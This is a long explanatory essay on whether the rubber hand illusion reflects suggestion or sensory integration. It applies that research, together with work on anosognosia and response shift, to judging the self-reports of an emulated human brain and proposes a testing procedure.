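Roseboom and Lush (2022), in *Serious Problems With Interpreting Rubber Hand “Illusion” Experiments*, conclude that the existing ways of controlling for suggestion are invalid.

To test whether expectations cause the illusion, Lush and colleagues tried to change them without changing the strokes. They told 115 of the students that the brain needs about a third of a second to combine sight and touch, so the illusion would be stronger with strokes out of time. The students apparently didn't believe this and still expected a stronger illusion from strokes in time, so the experiment could not answer the question.

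### The case for the senses

In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in defense of the illusion. They argued that the illusion is the difference between ratings when the strokes are in time and ratings when they are not, rather than the rating in one condition. If suggestion produced this difference, the most suggestible students should have shown the largest one. Across all 353 students, however, the difference had almost no correlation with suggestibility (−0.07), and the data favored no relationship by a factor of nearly six. Even the least suggestible quarter, 88 students, agreed on average with the illusion statements when the strokes were in time and gave clearly lower ratings when they were not. Lush and colleagues had also planned to test the difference, and found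 no sign of a link in the group without hints.

Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, fitted a straight line to the ratings in each condition. With *s* for suggestibility, the lines are

rating, strokes in time = 0.33 + 0.58*s*

rating, strokes out of time = −1.47 + 0.68*s*

Lush and colleagues emphasized the slopes, which show that more suggestible people give higher ratings. Slater and Ehrsson later emphasized that the lines start 1.8 points apart.

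| Suggestibility | In time | Out of time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.47 | 1.80 |
| 1.6 (about average) | 1.26 | −0.38 | 1.64 |
| 3.75 (highest in the sample) | 2.50 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

Slater and Ehrsson also compared statistical models by how well they predicted ratings left out of the fitting. Removing the timing of the strokes worsened predictions over three times as much as removing suggestibility, and removing expectations made almost no difference. The effect of expectations also looks small in a rough calculation. Across students, one extra point of expectation went with a rating 0.33 points higher. In the group without hints, expectations for the two conditions differed by 1.3 points, which would account for about 0.4 of the 1.6-point difference in their ratings. This could be an underestimate, because a single question measures expectations imprecisely.

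An independent experiment is consistent with this. *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights into the sense* (Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari, 2020) compared 21 highly hypnotizable people with 19 who were hard to hypnotize. The highly hypnotizable group reported more ownership of the rubber hand overall, but stroking the real and rubber hands in sync raised ownership by a similar amount in both groups.

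The defenders' best evidence comes from experiments whose results are hard for participants to guess. When researchers increase the delay between sight and touch in small steps, the illusion fades gradually and disappears at around 200 to 300 milliseconds. Participants might guess that a delay weakens the illusion, but they would be unlikely to guess how long a delay it takes. They would be even less likely to guess that adding visual noise makes people tolerate longer delays. Slater and Ehrsson cite this effect as a prediction of the theory that the brain weighs how likely sight and touch are to have the same cause.

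### Two explanations for one gap

Lush and Seth (2022) replied that they would predict a constant gap. Suggestible and unsuggestible students expected about the same difference between the two conditions. On this account, the suggestible students met the expectation by producing the feeling, and the others by adjusting their answers.

Lush and Seth also analysed the three illusion statements separately. Average agreement was 1.9 and 1.2 for the two about touch, but 0.7 for the one about ownership. Their fitted line for ownership reaches 1, the mildest form of agreement, only for students who scored above 2 on suggestibility, the top 31 percent. The least suggestible students may therefore have felt touch on the rubber hand without feeling that the hand was theirs. This matters because researchers usually average all three statements.

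The explanation for the constant gap is less convincing. It works only if two different processes, feeling and faking, produce about the same difference at every level of suggestibility. It also makes the theory hard to refute with questionnaires, because a larger gap in suggestible people would support the theory and an equal gap would not count against it. Lush and Seth apply the same explanation to tasks where people choose between two rubber hands, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether expectations affect those tasks. But people's choices in such tasks are sensitive to delays of a few hundredths of a second, which would be difficult to fake.

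The defenders also make a weak argument. Ehrsson and colleagues, and Slater and Ehrsson, point out that the three groups of students reported equally strong illusions despite receiving different information. But the information had not changed what the students expected, so the result doesn't show whether different expectations would have changed their reports.

Both sides also cite ratings of the statement that the rubber hand began to resemble one's own, which serves as a control because resemblance isn't part of the illusion as researchers normally define it. Lush and colleagues think suggestible students may have hallucinated the resemblance. Ehrsson and colleagues suspect a general readiness to agree with odd statements, and found that subtracting this rating from the illusion ratings removed their link with suggestibility. *Individual Differences in the Rubber Hand Illusion Are Related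 to Sensory Suggestibility* also reports that a different kind of suggestibility affected ratings of some control statements. Ratings of a single control statement can't show whether people hallucinated what it describes or were simply inclined to agree.

The timing of the touches probably causes most of the difference between conditions, while suggestibility raises or lowers a person's ratings in both conditions. Researchers can remove much of suggestibility's effect by subtracting one condition's ratings from the other's. An emulated person's rating of their everyday body would have no second condition to subtract, so suggestibility would distort it more than it distorts the results of a typical experiment.

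### Do expectations affect drift and sweating?

Critics argue that suggestion and expectation can also affect drift and skin conductance, which researchers often use because they seem harder to influence. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* lists faking, imagination and reactance among the effects of knowing the hypothesis. In reactance, participants resist the expected result and hide a real effect. Lush and Seth report that people also correctly predict the usual results for drift and skin conductance, and hypnotic suggestion can change how much people sweat.

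People can predict a result without producing it, though, and the direct evidence is mixed. Suggestibility correlated only weakly with drift in the 353 students, and the data were inconclusive on whether expectations affected drift. In the experiment by Fiorio and colleagues, hypnosis increased drift in highly hypnotizable people and reduced it in the others.

Frisco, Bruno and Romano (2026) found a clearer effect in *Trust me, you are there*. Misleading verbal information changed where people felt their hand was, even before a virtual version of the illusion started. Embodiment did not increase until the illusion began. Words alone can therefore shift a hand's felt position, which is one more reason not to use drift as a measure of ownership. But the information was only about the hand's location, so a suggestion about ownership might still affect ownership.

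In *Multisensory correlations—Not tactile expectations—Determine the sense of body ownership*, Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues had 24 people watch a brush or a hand approach a rubber hand as if about to touch it. When nothing touched their real hand, they neither reported ownership nor showed a larger skin conductance response to a knife. This shows that expecting a touch is not enough to produce either effect, but the experiment did not vary whether people expected to feel ownership.

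### Newer attempts at a better control

One way around the problem is to test animals that can't guess the hypothesis. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025) describes a version of the illusion for mice. The animals' pupils shifted farther and for longer toward a threatened artificial limb after synchronous touches than after asynchronous ones. Suggestion is very unlikely to explain this, so matched touch must have some effect by itself. But a mouse can't report whether the limb feels like its own, and its eye movements might only show where its attention went.

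*Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement based on inverse multidimensional scaling* (2025) replaces the usual control, badly timed brushing, with a suggestion. For about 90 seconds, the experimenter suggests to participants that they can't move their arm. This is a fairer comparison because participants have reason to expect a strange experience of their arm in both conditions.

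*Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* (2025) proposes the most direct test so far, but it was posted without results. The plan is to take people in the top 10 percent for phenomenological control, give them the ordinary illusion, and then suggest that it will work in reverse. If they then felt more ownership of the rubber hand when the strokes were out of time than when they were in time, suggestion would have overridden the senses. Even a complete reversal would show only what the most suggestible tenth of people can do.

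### Being told whose body it is

Two Japanese experiments changed how people thought about a virtual body without changing what they saw or felt. The first, *Top-Down Influence Leads to a Reduced Sense of Body Ownership in Individuals* (Yamamoto and Nakao, 2022), analyzed results from 27 men who wore a headset and saw an avatar from behind. A virtual hand stroked the avatar's back while the experimenter stroked theirs, either in time or out of time, and then a knife stabbed the avatar. The men first did this without special instructions, and later while regarding the avatar's body as their own and while regarding it as a stranger's.

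Among the 19 men who scored below 70 on the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, matching the strokes affected both ratings and sweating more when the men regarded the body as their own than when they regarded it as a stranger's. One sentence of instruction therefore changed a supposedly objective measure, which supports the critics' warning about skin conductance.

Depersonalization also seemed to matter for sweating, but not for ratings. When the men regarded the avatar as their own, matched strokes had less effect on how much the knife made them sweat if they had higher depersonalization scores (a correlation of −0.42). Yamamoto and Nakao suggest that depersonalized people think of their bodies negatively, and that this carries over to any body they regard as theirs. They also suspect that some of the men reported ownership they did not feel because they feared seeming different.

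The evidence for this is thin. Yamamoto and Nakao calculated six correlations with depersonalization, and only this one was significant. Even with no real relationships, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time. Their second experiment, *The manipulation of top-down interpretation as one's symptomatic body reduces the sense*, did not find the correlation in its full group of 27 men, only among the 13 who had regarded the avatar as their own before they had to imagine it with stomach pain. The correlation was barely significant in that subgroup.

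The stomach pain had a clearer effect. Matched strokes no longer increased the men's sweating, but their ratings still showed the illusion. Yamamoto and Nakao trust the sweating more, because people told to regard a body as their own are almost bound to say it feels like theirs. The men may also have found it hard to identify with a body in pain when their own stomachs felt fine.

An emulated person would hear similar instructions from the start. Staff who welcomed them with "this is your body now" would be giving almost the same instruction as Yamamoto and Nakao, and might raise the person's scores without improving the body.

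### Testing a suggestible copy

*Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* starts from the rule that participants should not know the hypothesis. No tester could hide the hypothesis from an emulated person, who would know that everyone hopes the new body will feel like their own. They may have other reasons to say that it does, but suggestion could bias their reports even if they were trying to be honest. Suggestibility is a stable trait, so a faithful emulation of a suggestible person should be suggestible too.

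Some of the controls from the human debate could be used with an emulation. The simplest is to measure expectations. Before each test, the person would write down how they expect the body to feel and which answer they think the testers want. Over many tests with different touch delays, the testers could then estimate

rating = *a* + *b* × delay + *c* × expected rating + error

If *c* were large and *b* close to zero, the ratings would reflect the person's expectations and not the body. Estimating *b* and *c* requires many tests but only one person.

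A suggestibility score would be useful mainly for comparison. The original person could take the scale before the scan, and the emulated person could repeat it afterward. Based on the human data, a one-point rise in the score might by itself raise ratings of an illusion by about half a point. Nobody knows whether the same is true of ratings of an everyday body. Testers should not use the score to correct one person's ratings, because suggestibility explains less than a tenth of the differences between people.

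Hidden changes to the body would be the strongest control, and they would be easier in an emulation than in a laboratory, where participants can see what the experimenter is doing. The software could delay touch slightly without any visible sign. Testers could also vary what they tell the person, which gives four combinations:

| | Told that touch is delayed | Told that touch is normal |
|---|---|---|
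| **Touch is delayed** | Timing and expectation both act | Timing acts alone |
| **Touch is normal** | Expectation acts alone | Neither acts |

A fall in ownership would be due to suggestion in the lower left cell and to the body in the upper right cell. The delays would have to be small, since anyone would notice a half-second lag and stop believing the testers. The person would need to agree in advance to being given some false information, and the staff member who talks to them should not know which condition is running. Researchers could try the design now on people in headsets, after checking that participants believe what they are told, since the students in Sussex did not.

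Hidden changes would show whether the person's ratings respond to the body, but not whether a steady, high rating comes from a good simulation or from a feeling that the person produces. For the person's well-being this may not matter much, as long as the feeling lasts. But someone who expects life in a computer to feel unreal might develop real derealization as a result, especially if testers keep asking about it. Testers could reduce that risk by asking the person to describe their day in their own words before bringing out the list of symptoms.

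## Why might an emulation's reports about itself be wrong?

Suggestion can distort a person's answers even if their brain works perfectly and they have nothing to gain. An emulated person's answers could be wrong for more reasons, because other people would have built the brain model and would control the computer it runs on. A fault in the model might stop the person from noticing the fault, or they might get used to it. They might repeat what the original would have said, or say whatever keeps them running. The people in control might keep only the copies who seem well. Some of these problems would make scores look too healthy and others too ill, so no single correction would fix them all.

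### Paralyzed people who say they can walk

After a stroke, some people who can't move one side of their body say nothing is wrong with it. They may claim they can climb stairs, or that they have just raised an arm that didn't move. This unawareness is called anosognosia. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that between 15 and 54 percent of patients have it, depending on how clinicians test for it. Blind people can have it too. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who knew which hospital he was in and what month it was. He said he could see, but when doctors showed him scissors, he reported a white coat.

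Paralysis alone does not cause anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their paralysis. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) compared 95 paralyzed patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 79 who knew about it. They linked unawareness to damage in three brain networks, which help to monitor movement, direct attention to what matters, and maintain beliefs about oneself. No single network explained the unawareness. They suggest that unaware patients fail to update what they believed about their bodies before the stroke.

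In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues offer a similar account of unnoticed sight loss. To notice a loss, the brain has to predict normal vision, compare the prediction with what arrives from the eyes, and register the mismatch. If any step fails, there is no error signal, and people take its absence to mean that their sight is fine. This can happen without brain damage. In one study of 153 people with macular degeneration, an eye disease, 56 percent did not know they had blind spots, though some of the spots were as big as a hand held at arm's length.

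A badly built emulation could have the same problem. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that a faithful emulation would inherit the human capacity for mental disorder, and that mistakes in building it could add more. If a mistake weakened both the signals from the simulated body and the circuits that check them, the person might have very little sense of owning their body and still report that it felt normal. Their ownership score would then be too high and their depersonalization score too low. A strong sense of ownership can also be a symptom. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* describes patients who mistake another person's arm for their own if someone places it where theirs could be. When that arm moves, they say that they moved it.

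Scores could also get worse as the person gets better. Michel and colleagues describe a patient who saw everything as gray and blamed the lighting. He realized something was wrong with his eyesight only as his color vision came back over two months. If engineers partly repaired a fault in an emulation, the person might start complaining for the first time, and the engineers might conclude that the repair had done harm.

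Behavior sometimes reveals anosognosia. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* notes that some patients deny being paralyzed but avoid tasks that need the paralyzed limb. In an experiment described in *Implicit Selective Attention*, words connected with paralysis slowed such patients' responses, while neutral words did not. Clinicians can also ask patients and their caregivers whether the patient can do things like tie a knot, and compare the answers. This doesn't work for feelings, such as whether an arm feels like the patient's own, because caregivers can't observe them.

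### When the standard changes

*Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10. After the much worse pain of a kidney stone, they rate the same, unchanged chronic pain at 5 because their standard has changed. Psychologists call this effect on the score "response shift". Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, explain that it can also occur when people change their minds about what matters most or what a question means.

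The equation used earlier to compare two groups also works for one person at two times. With the same symbols, and ignoring error,

change in answer = *λ* × change in *η* + change in *τ*

An emulated person's rating of a feeling can change because the feeling has changed or because their standard for judging it has. Suppose they rate the unreality of their street at 8 in the first week and 3 a year later. The street may have come to feel more real, or they may have forgotten how real a street used to feel. If they have forgotten, the lower score would understate how unreal the street still feels. *Response shifting*, a 2026 review of interview studies, reports signs of changed standards in ten of 14 studies. For example, patients compared themselves with people in poorer health or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. An emulated person might similarly compare themselves with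 others who have cruder bodies.

Response shift seems fairly modest on average. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 171 studies and found that the average probability of detecting it in any one test was 20 percent. Its average size was 0.30 standard deviations, which may be too high because the analysis ignored the direction of each effect, so chance differences in opposite directions could not cancel out.

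A changed standard can also hide an improvement. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, asked 44 people with spinal cord injuries to value their health in two ways. They marked a point on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1), and they said how many of their remaining years they would give up to live the rest in perfect health. A person who would give up eight of 20 remaining years values their health at (20 − 8)/20, or 0.6.

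| Average value of current health | Early in rehabilitation | Months after going home |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the line | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Trading years | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout think patients had changed how they used the line, which hid most of their improvement. That is plausible, since the length of a year doesn't change. But people who have gone home may be less willing to give up years for other reasons, such as having their family around them. The method would be hard to use with an emulated person, who has no normal life expectancy to trade.

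A common way to detect response shift is the "then-test", in which people re-rate their earlier state by their present standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, probably because they had become stricter judges. The test depends on memory, and restarting an emulation from an early snapshot would not help, because it would restore the old standard along with the old feeling. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can prove that a question's meaning has changed.

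However, a score that returns to normal may be accurate. Sprangers and colleagues distinguish response shift from adaptation, which can reduce people's distress without changing what the questions mean to them. *Adaptation and illness severity* reports that disabled people are about as happy as others, and that healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes, yet 72 percent of the 65 in a survey described in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* said they were happy.

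The case for counting adaptation as recovery is especially strong for derealization, because the disorder is a feeling. If the street no longer feels unreal, there is nothing left to treat. The case is weaker for someone who has forgotten what food tasted like. They may be content, and a clinician could reasonably leave them alone, but they have lost something the original person had, so an engineer should still fix the simulated tongue.

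### Answers inherited from the original

A faithful emulation would also have the original person's opinions about emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans in the hope of reviving them later. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast "would continue to express enthusiasm about it by definition". An emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn that they were an emulation, unless they had come to terms with the possibility beforehand.

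The bias would therefore depend on the original's opinions. Enthusiasts' scores would tend to make them look healthier than they were, and doubters' scores would tend to make them look more ill. Early volunteers would presumably be mostly enthusiasts. Of the 22 respondents, 73 percent at least leaned toward thinking that emulation would be a real revival. Philosophers are less sure about a similar question. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40 percent thought that a teletransporter would kill its user, and 35 percent thought the user would survive.

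People can also report what they already know instead of what they are experiencing. When a doctor asked the patient who saw only gray whether colorless food was unpleasant, the patient said no, because he knew what color the food was: "Spinach, for example, is just green." An emulated person might say that coffee smells wonderful because they have always thought so, even if the simulated coffee smells of nothing.

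Comparing the emulation's answers with ones the original gave before the scan would remove some of this bias. If the original always said "fine" or avoided the ends of a scale, the emulation should do the same, and the habit would cancel out. The comparison would not remove bias caused by opinions about emulation, because those opinions should not have affected the earlier answers, which were about a biological body.

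An answer inherited from beliefs held before the scan may still be true. An enthusiast whose new body feels wonderful will say so, but the answer is weak evidence if they would have said it however the body felt. Questions about small physical details are safer, since few people go into a scan with firm views on how their left thumb will feel.

### Reasons to lie

An emulation's operators would have more power over it than any doctor has over a patient. They could pause it, edit it or replace it with an earlier version. Linssen and Koene expect ethical standards to differ between operators, and think moving to another operator could be difficult. McKenzie and colleagues mention the fear that the operator might not care about the person's interests.

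An emulated person might hide their distress so that nobody would pause or alter them, or exaggerate it to get a better body. Linssen and Koene note that test-takers may have reasons to fake good or bad results. Patients can also slant their answers without meaning to. Sprangers and colleagues warn that people who have put a lot of effort into a treatment tend to report more benefit from it, and someone who gave up their biological body will have put in more than almost anyone.

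Motives may even affect what a person is aware of. In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, Gainotti (2026) recalls that Joseph Babinski, who coined the term anosognosia, thought some patients might be protecting themselves by denying their paralysis. Michel and colleagues doubt that this explains most unnoticed sight loss, because many patients accept the loss once doctors demonstrate it. Still, an emulated person who can't return to their old body would have a strong motive not to notice that the new one feels wrong.

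An emulated person's answers could be biased in either direction, but the direction should be predictable from what happens after the test. If an operator paused everyone who scored 70 or more on the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, scores just below 70 would probably be unusually common in a large group of emulated people. If the operator instead gave better bodies to those who scored 70 or more, the excess would be at 70 or just above.

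Linssen and Koene point out that tests can include checks for exaggeration and inconsistency. These checks often flag very rare complaints as suspicious, which would be unfair to an emulated person, whose problems might be new to medicine. Operators would also have a motive to favor healthy scores if the law held them responsible for defects in an emulation, as Linssen and Koene suggest it might.

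### Keeping only the copies who seem well

An operator could get good reports without anyone lying, by making several copies and keeping one who is happy. Suppose an outsider thinks that a new method of emulation is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 90 percent of copies will say they feel well. If it is bad, 20 percent will say so anyway, for reasons like those above. After hearing a good report, the outsider should update as follows:

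new odds that the method is good = old odds × P(good report if good) / P(good report if bad)

With a single copy, the fraction is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the probability that the method is good rises from 50 to 82 percent. If the operator instead makes several copies, deletes all but one who reports feeling well, and introduces the outsider to that one, the fraction depends on the chance that at least one copy gives a good report.

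| Copies made | Chance of at least one good report if the method is good | If it is bad | Probability that the method is good after the outsider hears a good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50.3% |

With 20 copies, at least one will almost certainly report feeling well whether the method is good or bad, so the outsider learns almost nothing from that report. This assumes that the copies' answers vary independently, perhaps because each has slightly different settings. Identical copies would give the operator less to choose from. The outsider would recover most of the lost information by learning how many copies reported feeling well, since 18 out of 20 would suggest a good method and four out of 20 a bad one.

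Selection could also happen to one person over time. If an operator restored the last contented snapshot after every complaint, the person would not remember ever being unhappy, and their surviving record would contain no complaints. Well-meaning engineers who kept adjusting a model until the person reported feeling well would also be selecting for good reports, and might end up with a model that produces the reports without the well-being.

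If operators prefer good reports, this bias always makes scores look too healthy. Human studies have a milder version of the same bias. For example, the survey could have missed people who had given up virtual reality.

### Could the reports be right with nobody there?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a perfect functional duplicate of a person would give the same reports and would also be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's reports never change. If their experience faded along the way, they would at some point be describing bright colors while barely seeing any. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience.

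People with anosognosia can be badly wrong about what they see, but this does not refute Chalmers's argument. Their brains are damaged, and tests reveal what they have lost. In Chalmers's example, everything works as it did before.

Other philosophers think that a computer that copies everything the brain does might still have no experience at all. *Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of emulation, describes the biological theory of consciousness, associated with Ned Block. On this theory, consciousness depends on the brain's particular biological machinery, including the way it passes information between electrical and chemical forms.

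Block argues that being conscious of something is not the same as being able to report it. People who briefly see 12 letters in three rows can usually name only three or four. But if a signal picks out one row after the letters have vanished, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever one it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all 12. Other philosophers dispute this reading of the experiment, and *Everything and More* treats the biological theory as a serious possibility but not as established.

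A questionnaire cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect a perfect duplicate to give the same answers as the original. The fraction in the equation above is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. Recording the duplicate's simulated brain activity would not help either, because both sides expect that to match too.

The scales could still show whether an emulation works differently from the original. No real emulation would be a perfect duplicate, and the differences might affect the answers. *Everything and More* points out that a wiring diagram of the brain leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, neuromodulators act on every neuron and connection. Suppose an emulation built from wiring alone rated its ownership of its body at 3 out of 7, when the original had always given a 6. Chalmers would probably conclude that someone felt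 detached from their body. A supporter of the biological theory could say that nobody felt anything. Both could agree that the emulation was not working as the original did, and engineers could look for the cause.

### Why reports still matter

Reports are flawed, but they are the only direct evidence of distress. Researchers interpret brain signals using biological people's reports, so a tester who trusts a signal over an emulated person's own account is trusting those people's reports instead.

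Outsiders also judge unfamiliar lives poorly. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 36 percent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they had locked-in syndrome, and 39 percent were unsure. Yet people who have the syndrome rate their quality of life in roughly the same range as healthy people. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that these patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives tend to assume.

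These patients' answers make it unlikely that they were simply denying their situation. Of the 65 in the survey, 40 percent were dissatisfied with their social lives, 58 percent would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 7 percent wanted euthanasia.

Relatives or testers could make the same mistake about an emulated person. They might find living in a computer so horrible that they mistook contentment for a lack of insight, and then paused or altered someone who was happy. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* warns that people who decide for a patient may rely on values the patient held before the injury but no longer holds. It also distinguishes how satisfied people are with their lives from how they feel moment to moment. An emulated person might regret the scan and still enjoy most days, so testers should ask about both.

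Wrongly dismissing a complaint would usually be worse than wrongly believing one, because an unnecessary inspection only wastes some of the engineers' time, while ignoring a real problem leaves the person suffering. Testers should therefore look into complaints without first asking for proof, and should overrule a report only if they have specific evidence against it, such as behavior that contradicts it. They should also consider what the person stood to gain or lose by speaking. A complaint from someone who expects to be paused for making it deserves more weight than one that could get them a better body.

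## How could the measures be combined into a test of an emulation?

Each measure can mislead in its own way, so testers would need several of them, along with the same person's results from before the scan. No procedure for combining them exists. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating any brain emulation, and want future criteria to cover behavior in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. Koene (2025) says in *From Structure to Self* that an emulation that replaces a patient's brain must preserve the patient's subjective sense of self as well as their abilities.

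The human evidence suggests a procedure with five steps. It is only a proposal, and nobody has tried it, even on biological people.

1. Before the scan, test the person several times in their own body and in a virtual copy of the body they will get.
2. Use those results to work out how much each score varies when nothing has changed.
3. Test the emulated person on the first day, then repeatedly for at least six months of lived time.
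4. Restart the emulation from snapshots to measure the effects of practice, and make the simulated body slightly worse to check that the scores respond.
5. Look into every reliable change, and every disagreement between measures, before repairing anything.

### Before the scan

The scan would most likely destroy the original brain, as Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes, so testers would have to collect all the original person's results beforehand. They would need scores on every questionnaire and task they planned to use later, recordings of how the person reacts to a threat and to a sudden clap, and a suggestibility score.

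Results from the person's own body show what is normal for them. But the emulated person will have a new body, world and brain model all at once, and a drop in ownership could come from any of these. The sessions in the virtual copy help to separate them. Suppose someone's average ownership rating is 6.2 out of 7 in their own body and 4.8 in a headset that shows the planned one. A rating of 5.5 after the scan would mean that the new body feels more like their own than it did in the headset, but less than their old body did. A rating of 3.5 would suggest that something other than the body's appearance is wrong, perhaps the signals from inside it or the brain model.

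The headset is an imperfect control, because its wearer still has a real heart and real limbs. It also has faults that the emulation may not have, such as weight and a lag in the picture.

The sessions should be spread over a year or more. The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale covers the last six months, so two tests given two weeks apart share 92 percent of that period and should agree for that reason alone. The last weeks before the scan are a poor time for a baseline because the person may well be frightened or ill. If a dying volunteer has only those weeks, testers would have to accept wider margins of error.

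### How large a change counts?

People rarely give exactly the same answers twice, so testers need to know how large a difference could arise by chance. Psychologists often use the reliable change index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed in 1991. *suddengains*, a paper about software for tracking patients' progress, sets out the steps. They start from the spread of scores between people (SD) and the correlation between two testings (*r*):

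error in one score = SD × √(1 − *r*)

error in the difference between two scores = SD × √(2(1 − *r*))

change needed = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − *r*))

The 2 is there because both scores contain error, and the 1.96 because 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center.

With *r* = 0.9, a change must be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to count as reliable. With *r* = 0.391, the retest figure for the Spanish Cambridge scale, it must be at least about 2.2 standard deviations. Molina Castillo and colleagues found a standard deviation of 51 points in their patients, so these thresholds are 45 and 110 points. Under the higher threshold, a person's score could rise from 10 to 110, far past the cut-off of 70, without the change counting as reliable. The 110 points are only a rough illustration of the effect of poor reliability, because 0.391 is a kappa and the formula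 needs a correlation.

The threshold also depends on which group's standard deviation the testers use. The standard deviation was 37 points among the Spanish patients with schizophrenia and 64 among those with depression, which gives thresholds of 32 and 56 points even if *r* is 0.9 in both groups. Some researchers use Cronbach's alpha in place of *r*. The scale's alpha of 0.945 would lower the threshold to 33 points, but alpha is calculated from a single testing session, so it doesn't measure how much people's scores vary from week to week.

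It would be better to use the person's own variation. If *s* is the standard deviation of one person's scores when nothing has changed, and they take the test *n* times before the scan and *m* times after it, then

change needed = 1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With *r* = 0.9 and an SD of 51, *s* would be about 16 points. One test on each side gives the same 45-point threshold as before, while five on each side lower it to 20 points. If the testers had to estimate *s* from only five sessions, they should replace 1.96 with about 2.8, which raises the threshold from 20 to 28 points.

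Someone who had not changed would cross a measure's threshold 5 percent of the time. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, describes a change beyond the threshold as 95 percent likely to be more than measurement error, but the threshold does not establish that. With eight independent measures, an unchanged person would have a 34 percent chance of crossing at least one threshold. If only one measure crosses its threshold, the emulation should therefore be tested again before anyone changes it. If the baseline is accurate, the chance that any of the eight measures would cross its threshold twice in the same direction by luck is about 1 percent.

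A score below the threshold does not prove that the person is unchanged. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* explains that the index is a test for evidence against an initial assumption of no change. Testers should decide in advance how large a change they could tolerate, then check whether the results rule out anything larger. Suppose they choose 30 points on the Cambridge scale, and their margin of error is 20. If the score rises by 8 points, the true change could be anywhere from −12 to 28, which is within the limit. If it rises by 15, the true rise could be as much as 35, so they would need more tests.

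### The first day or the sixth month?

Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests right after the upload, before the person's view of themselves has time to shift. But if new emulations need time to learn their bodies, as Sandberg and Bostrom expect, a test on the first day could make an unfamiliar body look defective.

Repeated testing could separate the two effects because they should follow different courses. Unfamiliarity should be greatest at first and then fade, while a change in outlook should start near zero and grow. A fault in the model should lower the score on the first day and keep it low. A simple equation for the score on day *t* is

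score = original average − fault − unfamiliarity × e^(−*t*/10) − outlook × (1 − e^(−*t*/100))

Suppose the original's average ownership rating was 6. A fault lowers the emulation's rating by 0.5 points, unfamiliarity lowers it by 2 at the start, and a gloomier outlook eventually lowers it by 1. These numbers are invented, as are the 10 and 100 days.

| Day | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
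| Ownership rating | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

A single test would show a drop of 2.5 points on day 0, five times the size of the fault, or 1.5 points on day 300, three times its size. With enough tests between those days, testers could fit the curve and estimate all three amounts. Testing daily in the first week, weekly for the next two months and monthly after that would put most of the sessions where the curve bends most.

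The curve can't always show why scores stay low or rise. An emulation that couldn't learn would have a low, flat curve like that of any other faulty emulation, though here the fault would be the inability to learn. Scores could also rise because the person's outlook changed or because they began judging their body by a lower standard. One check is to include a task that outlook should hardly affect, such as detecting small delays between seeing and feeling a touch. A more intrusive check would be to move the person, with their agreement, into a slightly different body of the same quality. The new body should feel unfamiliar for a while, but the person's outlook would stay the same.

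### Tests that only an emulation allows

Repeated testing can itself change scores, because people get better at tasks and used to threats. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* uses a version of the index that subtracts the average change in a control group:

index = [(person's second score − first score) − (group's second average − first average)] / error in the difference

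*Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults* reaches the same result by shifting the whole range of acceptable changes by the average practice effect. Neither method would work for the first emulated person, because there would be no other emulated people to serve as a control group.

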